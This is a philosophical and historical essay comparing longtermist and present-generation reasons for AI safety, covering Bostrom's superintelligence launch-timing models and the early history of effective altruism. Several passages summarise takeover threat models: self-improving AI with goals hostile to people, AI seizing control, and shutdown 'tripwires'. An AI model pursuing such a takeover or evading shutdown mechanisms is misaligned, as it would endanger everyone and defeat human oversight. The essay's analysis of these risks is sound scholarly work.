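Some longtermists therefore need a stronger premise about AI than any in Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis. They must assume that AI could make civilisation safe almost permanently, and that it is dangerous enough to worry about now. A longtermist who doubts this can still argue for astronomical stakes by holding that existential risk is already very low, but Ord and many others who work on existential risk believe the opposite.

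## Where longtermist and present-generation reasons give different advice

A longtermist and someone who cares only about people alive now could both vote for the AI safety work in Shulman and Thornley's programme. That work would lower everyone's risk of death and cost about $30 per American over ten years. They might disagree if safety meant waiting decades for a technology that could cure their illnesses, if the danger would leave everyone alive, or if the programme were far more expensive.

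### Why a longtermist can wait

The best-known longtermist argument about the speed of technological progress begins with a case for going faster. In *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), to which Greaves and MacAskill trace their own argument, Bostrom considers the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. If ten billion people could live around each star, the region could hold 10²³ people at once. At a century per life, every second of delay in settling it would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If computers could run human minds, it would mean about 10²⁹ fewer. Anyone who thinks it good to add happy lives therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology.

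But a delay loses only a small part of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose our descendants could flourish for one billion years, each equally valuable. Starting ten million years late would lose 1% of the total. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would gain the same amount in expectation, because it would add a 1% chance of having that future at all. If the future lasts several billion years, a one-point reduction is worth a delay of well over ten million years. Our choices can change the date by only years or decades, so Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who counts future lives should simply "Minimize existential risk!"

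This comparison depends on how long the future could last, not on the number of lives per second, which multiplies both sides equally. The argument also leaves out the risks of waiting, although something else might well destroy a civilisation while it waited ten million years for one technology.

At the end of the 2003 paper, Bostrom considers what someone with a person-affecting view should do. If nobody alive will live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would take about 40 years from each of six billion people. Bostrom puts that loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. However, he thinks it overconfident to give less than a 1% chance to breakthroughs that would let some living people survive for vastly longer. With that possibility, people alive now have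 a great deal to lose from extinction, and also from dying of old age before the breakthroughs come. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance safety against speed, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety when the two conflict.

### The case for launching superintelligence soon

In 2026 Bostrom worked out that balance in detail. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone alive today will be dead within a century unless medicine improves enormously. A superintelligence that shared our goals might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

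His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

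(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest tolerable risk would fall to about 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, that limit would rise again to 67%.

People can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk before launching. In Bostrom's second model, everyone faces a 1-in-40 chance of dying in each year of waiting, and the risk from a launch falls by a fixed percentage each year. It is worth waiting as long as another year removes more risk than it adds in ordinary deaths. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk declines, his solution amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

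(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the right moment comes when the chance of killing everyone is 18.6%, whatever the starting risk. People should wait eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and more than nine years if it starts at 50%.

The table gives the best delay for several cases. The figures in brackets are the best delays for someone who values each year of life 3% less than the year before.

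| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now (launch now) | launch now (launch now) | launch now (never) | launch now (never) |
| 1% | launch now (launch now) | launch now (launch now) | launch now (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
| 10% | launch now (launch now) | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
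| 50% | 7 months (7.5 months) | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |

Discounting matters most when safety research is slow. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. If the only alternative is never to launch, the highest risk worth taking therefore drops from 97% to about 44%. But discounting can favor launching sooner if life after the launch would be much better than life now, because an impatient person also dislikes waiting for the improvement.

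A longtermist would wait far longer in the same circumstances. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the undiscounted model gives a delay of eight months. Someone who expected a billion good years would wait about 160 years, until another year of research reduced the risk by less than one part in a billion. Other dangers shorten the wait. Ord estimates existential risk this century at one in six overall and 10% from AI, which leaves about 0.08% a year from everything else. If a safe superintelligence would end those other risks, the longtermist should launch after roughly 30 years, when the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.7%. These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows how fast safety research reduces the risk, but they show that two people who agree completely about the danger can disagree widely about when to launch.

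Longtermist and present-generation reasons can again give the same advice if the risk is high enough. MIRI calls for a halt because it expects extinction by default. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, never launching is also the best choice if the risk is 99% and safety makes no progress. A longtermist could support a halt at a much lower risk, as long as the halt would not become permanent or expose humanity to greater dangers.

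### What the delay model leaves out

The model overstates the harm of a short delay, even for people who care only about the present generation. It assumes that 1 in 40 people die each year, because that rate gives the right average for the years they have left. But most people alive are not old, and the actual rate is less than a third of that, at about 0.8% a year (170,000 deaths a day). With the actual rate, the same formula gives a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. The delay should be a little shorter than 11 years, because the death rate will rise as today's population ages.

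Bostrom also considers people for whom each extra century of life is worth less than the last, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Such people should wait somewhat longer. Researchers may also learn much more by testing a finished system than by guessing at its design beforehand, so a pause of a few months or years once the system exists may improve safety more than an earlier pause of the same length. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop superintelligence faster than expected and then pause before using it widely.

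The best launch date also differs among people alive today. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose from an early launch and may not survive a long delay, while a healthy young person can wait longer. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best date earlier. People who all reject longtermism can therefore still disagree about speed.

Besides future generations, the paper leaves out digital minds and other possibilities that most people would find strange, and he says it doesn't by itself support any policy. A badly designed pause could, for example, push development into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban. A permanent ban would alarm a longtermist as well, because never developing a technology that humanity needs could permanently limit its potential.

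### Objections to counting only the living

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's restriction to people alive today a "deniability clause". He worries that policymakers will take the conclusion as advice, while Bostrom can say he was only exploring one moral view. In an online discussion of his own paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated view, and that philosophers should work out what each part implies.

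The paper states the restriction in its title and abstract, but its conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only on a person-affecting view. Häggström's worry about how people will read it is therefore reasonable. His description of the paper as an argument for rushing ahead is less fair, because waiting for years is the best choice in many of the cases it models.

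Häggström also objects that the calculation leaves out what people want. A person may care about their own long life and still refuse to risk everyone else's life for it. Bostrom argues that concern for others could roughly cancel out, because grandparents might want a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, while young people might want to hurry for the sake of their parents. That may be right for people who are alive at the same time, but it does not work for future generations, who gain nothing from a launch a few years earlier and would never be born if it killed their ancestors.

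The evidence we have about what people want is mixed. A defender of the paper noted that people save little, have fewer children than ever and argue about politics mostly in terms of current voters' interests. He also cited a survey in which most people, when asked plainly, did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. Shulman and Thornley report that only 23% did, but that the share rose to 50% when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life now. Many people apparently care about the distant future once they think about it, but the survey didn't measure how many years of their own lives they would give up for it.

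In the model, accepting even a small sacrifice makes the best delay much longer. One reader recalculated the delays for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk that the launch kills everyone starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%. People who care mostly about the present generation could therefore favour a delay closer to a longtermist's.

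The same reader based another objection on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of people who die. Suppose we could give 3% of humanity very long lives by killing the other 97%. The simplest model treats this as equal to a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. Most people would find the killing monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the killing leaves about 240 million people who can have descendants.

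Bostrom replied that the model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to conclude from it that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology is not, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. This answers the charge that he would approve of the killing. It does not explain why the model treats losing nearly everyone the same as losing everyone, which follows from counting only people alive now.

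Häggström thinks the missing issue is consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, but that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. The case for requiring majority consent doesn't depend on longtermism. A patient may refuse an operation that would raise her life expectancy, and a surgeon who operates anyway has wronged her even if she recovers.

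Medicine may also be able to slow ageing without superintelligence, in which case far fewer people would die while waiting for it. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, and says it might then make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI. A critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though Bostrom admits it would greatly change the result. The omission matters more now than it would have a decade ago, because AI systems weaker than superintelligence may speed up medical research.

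### Catastrophes that leave people alive

Extinction is the worst outcome in Bostrom's calculation. One reader objected that AI could cause something worse, such as a few powerful people gaining permanent control over everyone else. Someone who cares only about the present generation has good reason to fear that, but their reasons differ from a longtermist's, and how much they would sacrifice to prevent it may differ too.

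If a dictatorship took power in 2030 with the help of AI, whether it lasted 40 years or a million would make no difference to the life of someone with 40 years left to live, but a longtermist would regard the longer dictatorship as vastly worse. If superintelligence extended human life to 1,400 years, living people would have a much larger stake in how long the regime lasted. The two views therefore become more alike if one accepts the optimism about medicine that underlies the case for developing AI quickly.

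The EA Forum essay *X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism* argues that extinction is the only existential risk we can easily justify preventing without longtermism. The other existential risks it describes include a permanent loss of technology, centuries of stagnation, and "value lock-in", in which one set of values permanently governs the future. To call these outcomes existential catastrophes, we need an idea of what humanity could otherwise have achieved over the long term.

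That is true of the concept, but several readers pointed out that a person can want to prevent the event for other reasons. A collapse that destroyed modern technology would be terrible for the people who lived through it. An AI that seized control and imposed the wrong values might kill us, and preventing this is also the aim of researchers who try to make AI systems share human goals. One reader added that most projects called longtermist require only that we care about our grandchildren or great-grandchildren. The essay's defenders answered that many things would be bad for people today, and that preventing a permanent loss of technology becomes a much higher priority once the long-term future counts for a lot.

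Stagnation is a stronger example for the essay. If humanity stayed comfortable and free at its present level of technology for as long as the Earth remained habitable, the people alive now would miss some medical advances, but most would live much as they expect to. A longtermist might consider this one of the greatest losses possible, because our descendants would never reach the stars or develop in ways we can't imagine. Calling this outcome a catastrophe seems to require giving great weight to lives in the distant future.

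The two views can also rank familiar dangers differently. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance of one that causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%, because humanity would probably recover from the others. Shulman and Thornley assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill at least five billion people. Ord's 10% risk from AI is then twice the risk from nuclear war if we count all catastrophes of that size, and a hundred times the risk if we count only existential ones. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect a strongly longtermist government with a fixed budget to move money from reducing nuclear risk to reducing the risks from AI and pandemics. The shift might be smaller than these ratios suggest, because a nuclear war that humanity survived could still leave it more exposed to later dangers or give worse societies control of the future.

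### Making the future better as well as longer

Preventing catastrophes may not be a longtermist's best option either. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) distinguishes work on "Surviving", which makes extinction, permanent disempowerment and similar near-term catastrophes less likely, from work on "Flourishing", which improves the future we get if we avoid them. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell 2025) models the expected value of the future as approximately the product of S and F. S is the chance that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, and F is the future's expected value if we do, as a share of the value of the best future we could feasibly achieve.

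MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future that, if we survive, is only 10% as good as it could be. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible future. Eliminating every threat to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving that future from 10% to 12.5% of its potential would do as much good as eliminating the risk to survival. If survival is 95% likely and the future is 5% as good as it could be, the potential gain from improving the future is 361 times the potential gain from ensuring survival.

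These figures compare complete solutions to the two problems, and nobody has a complete solution to either. On the first set of figures, an extra dollar does more good spent on flourishing than on survival only if the share of the flourishing problem it solves is at least 1/36 of the share of the survival problem it would solve. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his proposal is that work on flourishing may not be able to succeed. He concludes that flourishing is roughly as high a priority as survival, and isn't confident that it is higher. The 10% is also a judgement about the best feasible future, and he says we have almost no idea what that future would be like.

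The low figure could describe a world that most of us would consider wonderful. MacAskill imagines a society like ours without its worst faults and with plenty of everything we now want. He thinks it might still be far less valuable than the best futures. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a near-best future is a narrow target that even a world of great abundance could miss.

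Someone concerned only with people alive now would have little reason to aim for flourishing. They might regard AI safety as complete once AI systems reliably did what people asked and nobody could use them to cause a disaster. MacAskill's examples of work on flourishing go further. He wants advanced AI to have good values and reflect on them as well as accept correction from humans, and he wants people to think about who may claim resources in space and what rights digital beings should have. Another of his examples, preventing a small group from gaining too much power, would also protect people alive now.

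He expects others to neglect flourishing partly because self-interest already gives them a reason to prevent near-term catastrophes. He also says special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival. A longtermist who accepts his argument might therefore leave some AI safety work to others and work on problems that hardly anyone else has a motive to solve.

### How much the present generation should pay

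People who agree on which risks to reduce could still disagree about how much to spend on reducing them. The present-generation case supports spending only until another safety measure would cost people more than the protection is worth to them. Shulman and Thornley argue that the best-known longtermist case has no comparable limit. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, then even a tiny reduction in existential risk could justify enormous sacrifices now.

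We can see the problem by combining two figures used earlier. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 100 million lives in expectation. If a government valued each life at the $7 million it would pay to save an American today, it should be willing to spend $700 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year.

Shulman and Thornley suggest that a government following this reasoning might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that posed even a very small existential risk. It could also build self-sustaining underground colonies, whose residents would be permanently cut off and trained to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Strict regulation could also deprive people of new medicines. A democratic government that tried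 this would lose most of its voters, and Shulman and Thornley think that imposing it against their wishes would be wrong as well as impractical.

Ord disagreed in a public exchange about the chapter. He pointed out that we can believe all people matter equally, wherever they were born, without thinking that a government may force its citizens to make vast sacrifices for foreigners. We can likewise value people equally across time and still limit what anyone may demand of the present generation. He also argued that extinction can seem especially bad for reasons that don't involve a huge future population. Someone might feel bound to the roughly 10,000 generations before us and not want ours to break the chain. That feeling doesn't imply that we should spend without limit.

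Ord added that longtermists' actual proposals are modest. In *The Precipice* (2020), he wrote that the world spent less than a thousandth of a percent of its output on reducing existential risk. He suggested raising this at least a hundredfold, so that we would spend more on protecting humanity's future than on ice cream, and perhaps to 1% in the longer term. He thought this was close to Shulman and Thornley's proposal, which he put at 2% of a year's American output. But they proposed spending $400 billion over a decade, which is about 0.2% of American output a year, a fifth of Ord's long-term target.

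In reply, one of the chapter's authors accepted that some longtermist arguments don't lead to extreme sacrifices, and said that the criticism applied to the argument from an enormous future population. He was concerned that a government couldn't use the other arguments to decide when to stop spending, because they give no minimum reduction in risk that would justify spending a billion dollars.

Both sides seem partly right. Ord shows that a longtermist can consistently oppose extreme sacrifices. But the limit on sacrifice then comes from rights, political principles or doubts about one's own moral views, and depends little on longtermism's estimate of what is at stake. Cost-benefit analysis does give a figure for the limit, but partly by counting only what present citizens would pay.

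Shulman and Thornley think that longtermists would lose little by accepting that figure in politics. They argue that the most effective ways to reduce existential risk already pass a cost-benefit test, and that each further measure achieves less. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered disease escapes and infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the chance of an escape would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. If an early-warning system had already halved the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe, the safer laboratories would reduce the total risk by only a quarter of a point.

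Refuges are the clearest exception, because they do so little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would let citizens' moral commitments count in the analysis, including any wish to protect future generations. The US Department of Justice did something similar when it assessed a rule on access to public buildings. It noted that the rule would be worthwhile if people who didn't use wheelchairs would pay even a few pennies each on average to help those who did. If those commitments counted, longtermists could try to persuade people to pay for refuges, without asking the government to overrule those who would not.

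It is less clear that this compromise would work for the speed of AI development. Shulman and Thornley's argument about diminishing returns mainly concerns spending. But if Bostrom is right about the medical benefits, a long delay would mean the deaths of many living people who might otherwise have lived for centuries. In the earlier example, the present-generation calculation led to a launch at an 18.6% risk of extinction, and the longtermist one at about 0.7%. Few longtermists would consider that difference small, even if both governments had spent the same amount on safety research.

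## What documents from 2000 to 2015 show

Longtermist and present-generation reasons can lead to different advice about AI, so it matters which reasons people had when they built the early organisations. What they wrote at the time is usually better evidence than later recollections, which are influenced by knowing how things turned out. But writers choose what to mention based on their readers, and may tell utilitarians on an internet forum things they would leave out of a newspaper column. The word "longtermism" can't help identify their reasons, since nobody proposed it until 2017.

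### The Singularity Institute's reasons

People feared a machine takeover long before the Singularity Institute existed. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) starts the history of the subject with the mathematician Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. His prediction concerns whoever is alive when machines take control, and it doesn't depend on how much later generations matter.

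Yudkowsky was at first enthusiastic about building superintelligence. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he first wrote as a teenager in 1996, he said he had had enough of disease, old age and a planet on which 150,000 people die every day. He thought that machines far more intelligent than humans would end all this, and that they would work out for themselves what was right. The institute he co-founded in 2000 set out to build such a machine. His main reason for hurrying was that living people were suffering and dying, and Bostrom used a similar daily death toll 30 years later to argue against waiting too long for superintelligence.

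Over the next few years, Yudkowsky stopped believing that intelligence would make a machine good. The institute's aim became "Friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that would stay good for people however capable it became. The institute still hoped to build this AI itself, so preventing harm was not yet its only purpose.

Yudkowsky set out his worry about AI most fully in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom co-edited. The chapter was already circulating before the book came out in 2008. He argued that an AI able to improve its own design might become vastly more capable in a short time, that most of the goals it could have would leave no room for us, and that it would have other uses for the atoms in our bodies. The argument concludes that everyone alive would die. He also hoped that humanity's descendants would spread to other stars, but the argument does not depend on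 that hope or on any other premise about the far future. In a companion chapter on psychological biases, he complained that people who would never hurt a child will hear about human extinction and remark that perhaps our species doesn't deserve to survive. He wanted readers to think of extinction as a very large number of ordinary deaths.

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk starts instead from the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and treats badly programmed superintelligence as one of many possible causes, along with engineered diseases and nuclear war. It appeared in a journal for transhumanists, who want to use technology to lengthen life and extend human abilities. Yudkowsky was part of the same circle. So by 2003 a small group had two arguments for worrying about AI, one starting from the technology itself and the other from the long-term future.

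Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, cites two appeals from 2002, one of them by the Singularity Institute, that presented transhumanist projects as the best use of a donation in terms of lives saved or improved per dollar. This was an early version of effective altruism's way of comparing charities, five years before GiveWell existed.

### Extinction as a bargain for donors

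Jason Matheny, who worked on public health, made the comparison in more detail. He posted a paper, *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, online in 2006. In a comment on Felicifia, a utilitarian's blog that later became a forum, he recommended reducing existential risk as the most cost-effective way for donors to save lives. His worked example was a system to detect and deflect asteroids.

A later Felicifia thread, *Existential risk reduction cost effectiveness*, gives Matheny's result as 0.4 happy life-years per dollar, or $2.50 per life-year, if later years count as much as earlier ones. For comparison, bednets that save a child for $4,000 and give that child another 60 years cost about $67 per life-year. Matheny's figure assumes that humanity will live about 10¹⁶ life-years in total, roughly what ten billion people would have if our species lasted another million years.

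The thread called Matheny's estimate far too modest. If 10²³ people could live in the Virgo Supercluster for 10¹¹ years, the future would contain 10³⁴ life-years, 10¹⁸ times as many as Matheny had assumed. Even with only a 1% chance of this happening, a dollar spent on asteroids would buy four million billion years of happy life. This reasoning is longtermist but doesn't involve AI. The assumption about space settlement multiplied the result by 10¹⁶, far more than any difference between two asteroid programmes could, so the details of a project matter little once the future is that large.

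Matheny also contributed to the other half of the movement, its work on poverty. According to Gleiberman, Ord credits him with the idea of using public-health statistics to compare charities, and Giving What We Can used this method to choose its recommendations.

Carl Shulman put AI at the centre of the argument in a Felicifia post that Gleiberman dates to 4 June 2007. A forum user called blakestacey later quoted the post at length to mock it. Shulman wrote that after years of studying existential risks he had concluded that the greatest was an AI with badly specified goals. Unless its programmers solved very hard problems in philosophy and computer science, it might "eliminate all utility within our future light-cone", destroying everything of value in the region of space we could ever affect. He was therefore learning about the technology and trying to raise his earning power so that he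 could spend most of a large income on the problem.

Shulman was writing for utilitarians and expected many of them to doubt that AI was coming. He argued that the stakes were many orders of magnitude greater than those of good conventional causes, such as vaccine research, and that an AI disaster was much more likely than an asteroid impact. He concluded that even utilitarians who thought it very unlikely that anyone would build such an AI in the coming decades should put real effort into learning about it. Shulman himself thought the risk was high, so he may not have needed the longtermist argument he offered to sceptics.

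Matheny, posting as "gaverick", replied that he was inclined to agree but wanted to read something more rigorous. He had forwarded Yudkowsky's chapter and other essays to people he knew, who were unimpressed by the informal style. Shulman suggested Bostrom's work, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's for information about computing power and brain imaging. The exchange contains both ideas in nearly their modern form, four years before effective altruism had a name, but it took place among a few utilitarians on a small website.

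### A pledge to fight poverty

When Ord first wrote about Giving What We Can on Felicifia in the same year, he already knew the argument about extinction. He later recalled that Bostrom had introduced him to existential risk on the day they met in Oxford in 2003, and that they had talked about it ever since. Ord and Bostrom wrote a paper together in 2004 on the ethics of improving human abilities, and Ord was on the staff of the Future of Humanity Institute by February 2007. Bostrom also helped design Giving What We Can's first logo.

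Yet the reasons Ord gave for starting the group concerned people suffering at the time, not the future. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* quotes him in September 2007 recalling late-night arguments about ethics as an undergraduate. Friends would try to refute him by asking why, if he believed what he said, he didn't give all his money to people starving in Africa. The more he thought about the idea, the more sensible it seemed. He worked out that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24. If he kept living like a student on a professor's salary, he could donate roughly £1 million over his lifetime, enough for about 42,000 cures.

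Ord launched the group in November 2009 with MacAskill and Bernadette Young, a doctor. Its members promised to give at least a tenth of their earnings "to fight poverty in developing countries", as quoted in the Catholic magazine Commonweal. Members could not use this money to support the Singularity Institute. In the first year, 64 people joined and together promised about $21 million.

The group described itself to outsiders in the same terms. In *How Many Lives Should I Save?*, the Oxford philosopher Savulescu explained Ord's calculation that someone on the British median income of £18,500 could save 1,350 lives by keeping £9,000 a year and giving away the rest for 40 years. That comes to about £280 a life, far less than the $4,000 that Greaves and MacAskill later used for bednets. Oxford submitted the group to a national assessment of university research under a title that called its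 work a "Fight Against Poverty in the Developing World", as REF's *Giving What We Can* shows.

Ord was open about his interest in both poverty and catastrophic risks. DCP3's *Toby Ord*, a short biography for a project on health priorities in poor countries, introduces him as the founder of a society dedicated to eliminating poverty. It then mentions his fellowship in a programme on the impacts of future technology, his contribution to the Future of Humanity Institute's research, and his questions about global catastrophic risks. Ord kept the group's purpose separate from this other work, and a person can run a poverty charity and study extinction without thinking that either requires the other.

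The pledge kept its restriction for about five years. In October 2014 the group asked its members whether to change the wording, and soon afterwards it adopted a version that let them give to whichever organisations could most effectively improve the lives of others. From then on, a donation to AI safety could count towards the tenth. People who joined in the founding years had therefore made a promise only about poverty.

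### What 80,000 Hours told students

The first readers of 80,000 Hours' career advice got a more mixed picture. Gleiberman cites a July 2011 comment on Felicifia as evidence that existential risk was part of the organization's mission from the start, and the titles of its early web pages support this. The first of its "High Impact Interviews", published by early 2012, was with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, about existential risk research there. In April 2012, 80,000 Hours reported that the institute was looking for remote researchers, and interviewed Aubrey de Grey, who wanted medicine to let people live to 1,000. By May, its list of causes included a page on the Future of Humanity Institute.

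The same site published Scott Alexander's essay *Dead Children Currency*, which argued that the $800 spent on a laptop could instead save a child's life in Africa. The site's best-known advice was to take a highly paid job and give away much of the income, which could serve any cause. In 2012 the site covered both poverty and AI, though readers had to do some browsing to find the material on AI. The far future became a subject of its own in 2013, with *How Important Are Future Generations?* by Ben Todd and *Influencing the Far Future* by Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later became a leading AI safety researcher.

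In a June 2012 Felicifia discussion about donating to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill wrote that new effective altruists tended to start with global poverty or animal suffering, then heard the arguments for reducing existential risk, took them seriously, and were often convinced. Gleiberman quotes the remark as proof that the movement was always intensely focused on this agenda. It proves that MacAskill knew of the pattern and approved of it within months of the centre's founding. But he was writing to utilitarians, many of whom already cared about extinction and wanted to know whether the centre deserved their money, so he had a reason to stress this effect of its work. He was also writing about existential risk in general, not about AI.

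Beckstead's record from these years shows how much the message depended on the audience. In 2010 he helped found the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, at Rutgers University, with Mark Lee and Tim Campbell. When journalists asked about it, he talked about giving to poor people far away, and someone who saw him on television would have had no reason to suspect that he was also writing a thesis about the far future. An extract from the thesis, on existential risk, won a competition held by the Future of Humanity Institute in 2011. As far as anyone can tell, he was sincere about both activities, since he was giving away his own money.

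### GiveWell keeps its distance

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who came from finance, founded GiveWell in 2007 because they wanted to give to good charities and couldn't find out which ones worked. They recommended programmes with strong evidence, such as distributing bednets, and according to the EA Forum, GiveWell funded only global health and development before 2014. This suggests that neither AI nor the long-term future was essential to effective altruism, since GiveWell was its best-known charity evaluator.

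Karnofsky knew the people who worried about AI, however, and liked how they thought. In a GiveWell (2010) blog post, he wrote that the values of several people around the Singularity Institute overlapped strongly with GiveWell's, because they considered every option for doing good and put results first. He believed AI carried enormous risks and benefits and thought it a shame that many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He planned to attend its annual conference and said he was open to changing his mind in either direction.

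The next year Karnofsky questioned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn hoped that researchers would develop tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if its behaviour strayed from what its makers expected. He admitted that such tools were hard to value because nobody knew how long it would be before AI made them necessary. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue. They disagreed about whether work done now could help, an empirical premise that someone can doubt whatever they think about future generations.

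His full criticism followed in May 2012. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, told readers of LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had founded, why he would not recommend the institute. He had several objections to its ideas:

- An AI designed to pursue "Friendly" goals would be extremely dangerous even if its makers were careful, because any mistake in the goals could be fatal.
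- The institute had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts on its conclusions, and a tool, which only reports them. Google Maps works out the best route to a destination and displays it, but leaves the driving to us. Karnofsky thought that developers would probably build very powerful tools first, which would make the whole problem easier.
- The disaster that the institute described required many particular things to happen, and its supporters had not noticed how much this lowered the probability.

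He also found that the institute had achieved little and had few endorsements from outside experts. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, replied that the complaints were either correct or not yet addressed by the institute in clear writing.

Part of Karnofsky's post addressed the argument that the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected it as a case of "Pascal's mugging", in which someone gets your money by promising an enormous reward that you can't quite rule out. By 2016 he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and he recalled that most of the institute's supporters he had met in this period relied mainly on that argument (Karnofsky 2016). If he remembered correctly, many early donors to AI safety needed a premise about huge stakes, even though Yudkowsky's published case for the danger did not. These donors may have doubted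 that the institute would succeed, whatever they thought of the danger.

In the 2012 post, Karnofsky called reducing the risk of global catastrophes, and of human extinction in particular, a relatively promising cause, although some readers have taken the post as evidence that the movement once rejected existential risk. He argued that a good cause does not justify funding a weak organisation just because no other is working on it. Within days of that post, he published *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (Karnofsky, 2012), which set out priorities for GiveWell Labs, the branch that looked beyond proven charities. The list included global catastrophic risks, scientific research and the reform of academic incentives. He thought that money spent on preventing and preparing for catastrophes might do at least as much good as money spent on global health.

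The example in that entry was climate change, and the comparison with global health doesn't make clear whose lives he was counting, so this evidence doesn't justify calling the list longtermist. It does show that in 2012 one of the movement's most influential figures could favour work on catastrophes, doubt the leading AI safety organisation, and still recommend bednets to the public. At a board meeting the following January, he said he had never believed that strong evidence was the only way to do the most good, and that GiveWell had had other reasons for starting with proven programmes.

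Karnofsky's interest continued to grow, and in *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks* (2013) he considered what might go wrong in a world that he expected to benefit greatly from further economic development. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014), Berger defined the risks that interested GiveWell and Good Ventures as those bad enough to change humanity's very long-term trajectory, so by then the far future was part of the definition of the cause. The change at GiveWell took about two years and happened in posts for readers who followed the research closely. The charities that GiveWell recommended to the public still worked on global health and poverty.

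### The long-term future gets a heading

In the summer of 2013, staff from GiveWell, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, MIRI and several other groups spent a week near San Francisco at the first Effective Altruism Summit. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose argument about saving a drowning child inspired Giving What We Can, gave one of the main speeches. Karnofsky, Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel gave the others.

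Muehlhauser published *Four Focus Areas of Effective Altruism* on LessWrong shortly afterwards. The four areas were poverty reduction, "meta" work such as promoting effective altruism itself, the long-term future, and animal suffering. He put MIRI under the long-term future and described its goal as a Friendly AI that could make astronomical numbers of future people much better off. The post was meant to explain the whole movement, and it gave existential risk the same standing as poverty. It treated AI safety as part of what we now call longtermism, without a heading of its own.

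Muehlhauser, who drew up the list, ran the main AI safety organisation, so he had an interest in presenting AI safety as one of the movement's main strands. He was also writing on a forum where many readers already shared his concern. But the guests at the summit were real, and someone who wanted to promote MIRI could have given AI more than a place under another heading. He could also have described AI as a danger to everyone now alive, as Yudkowsky had, but he focused on future people instead.

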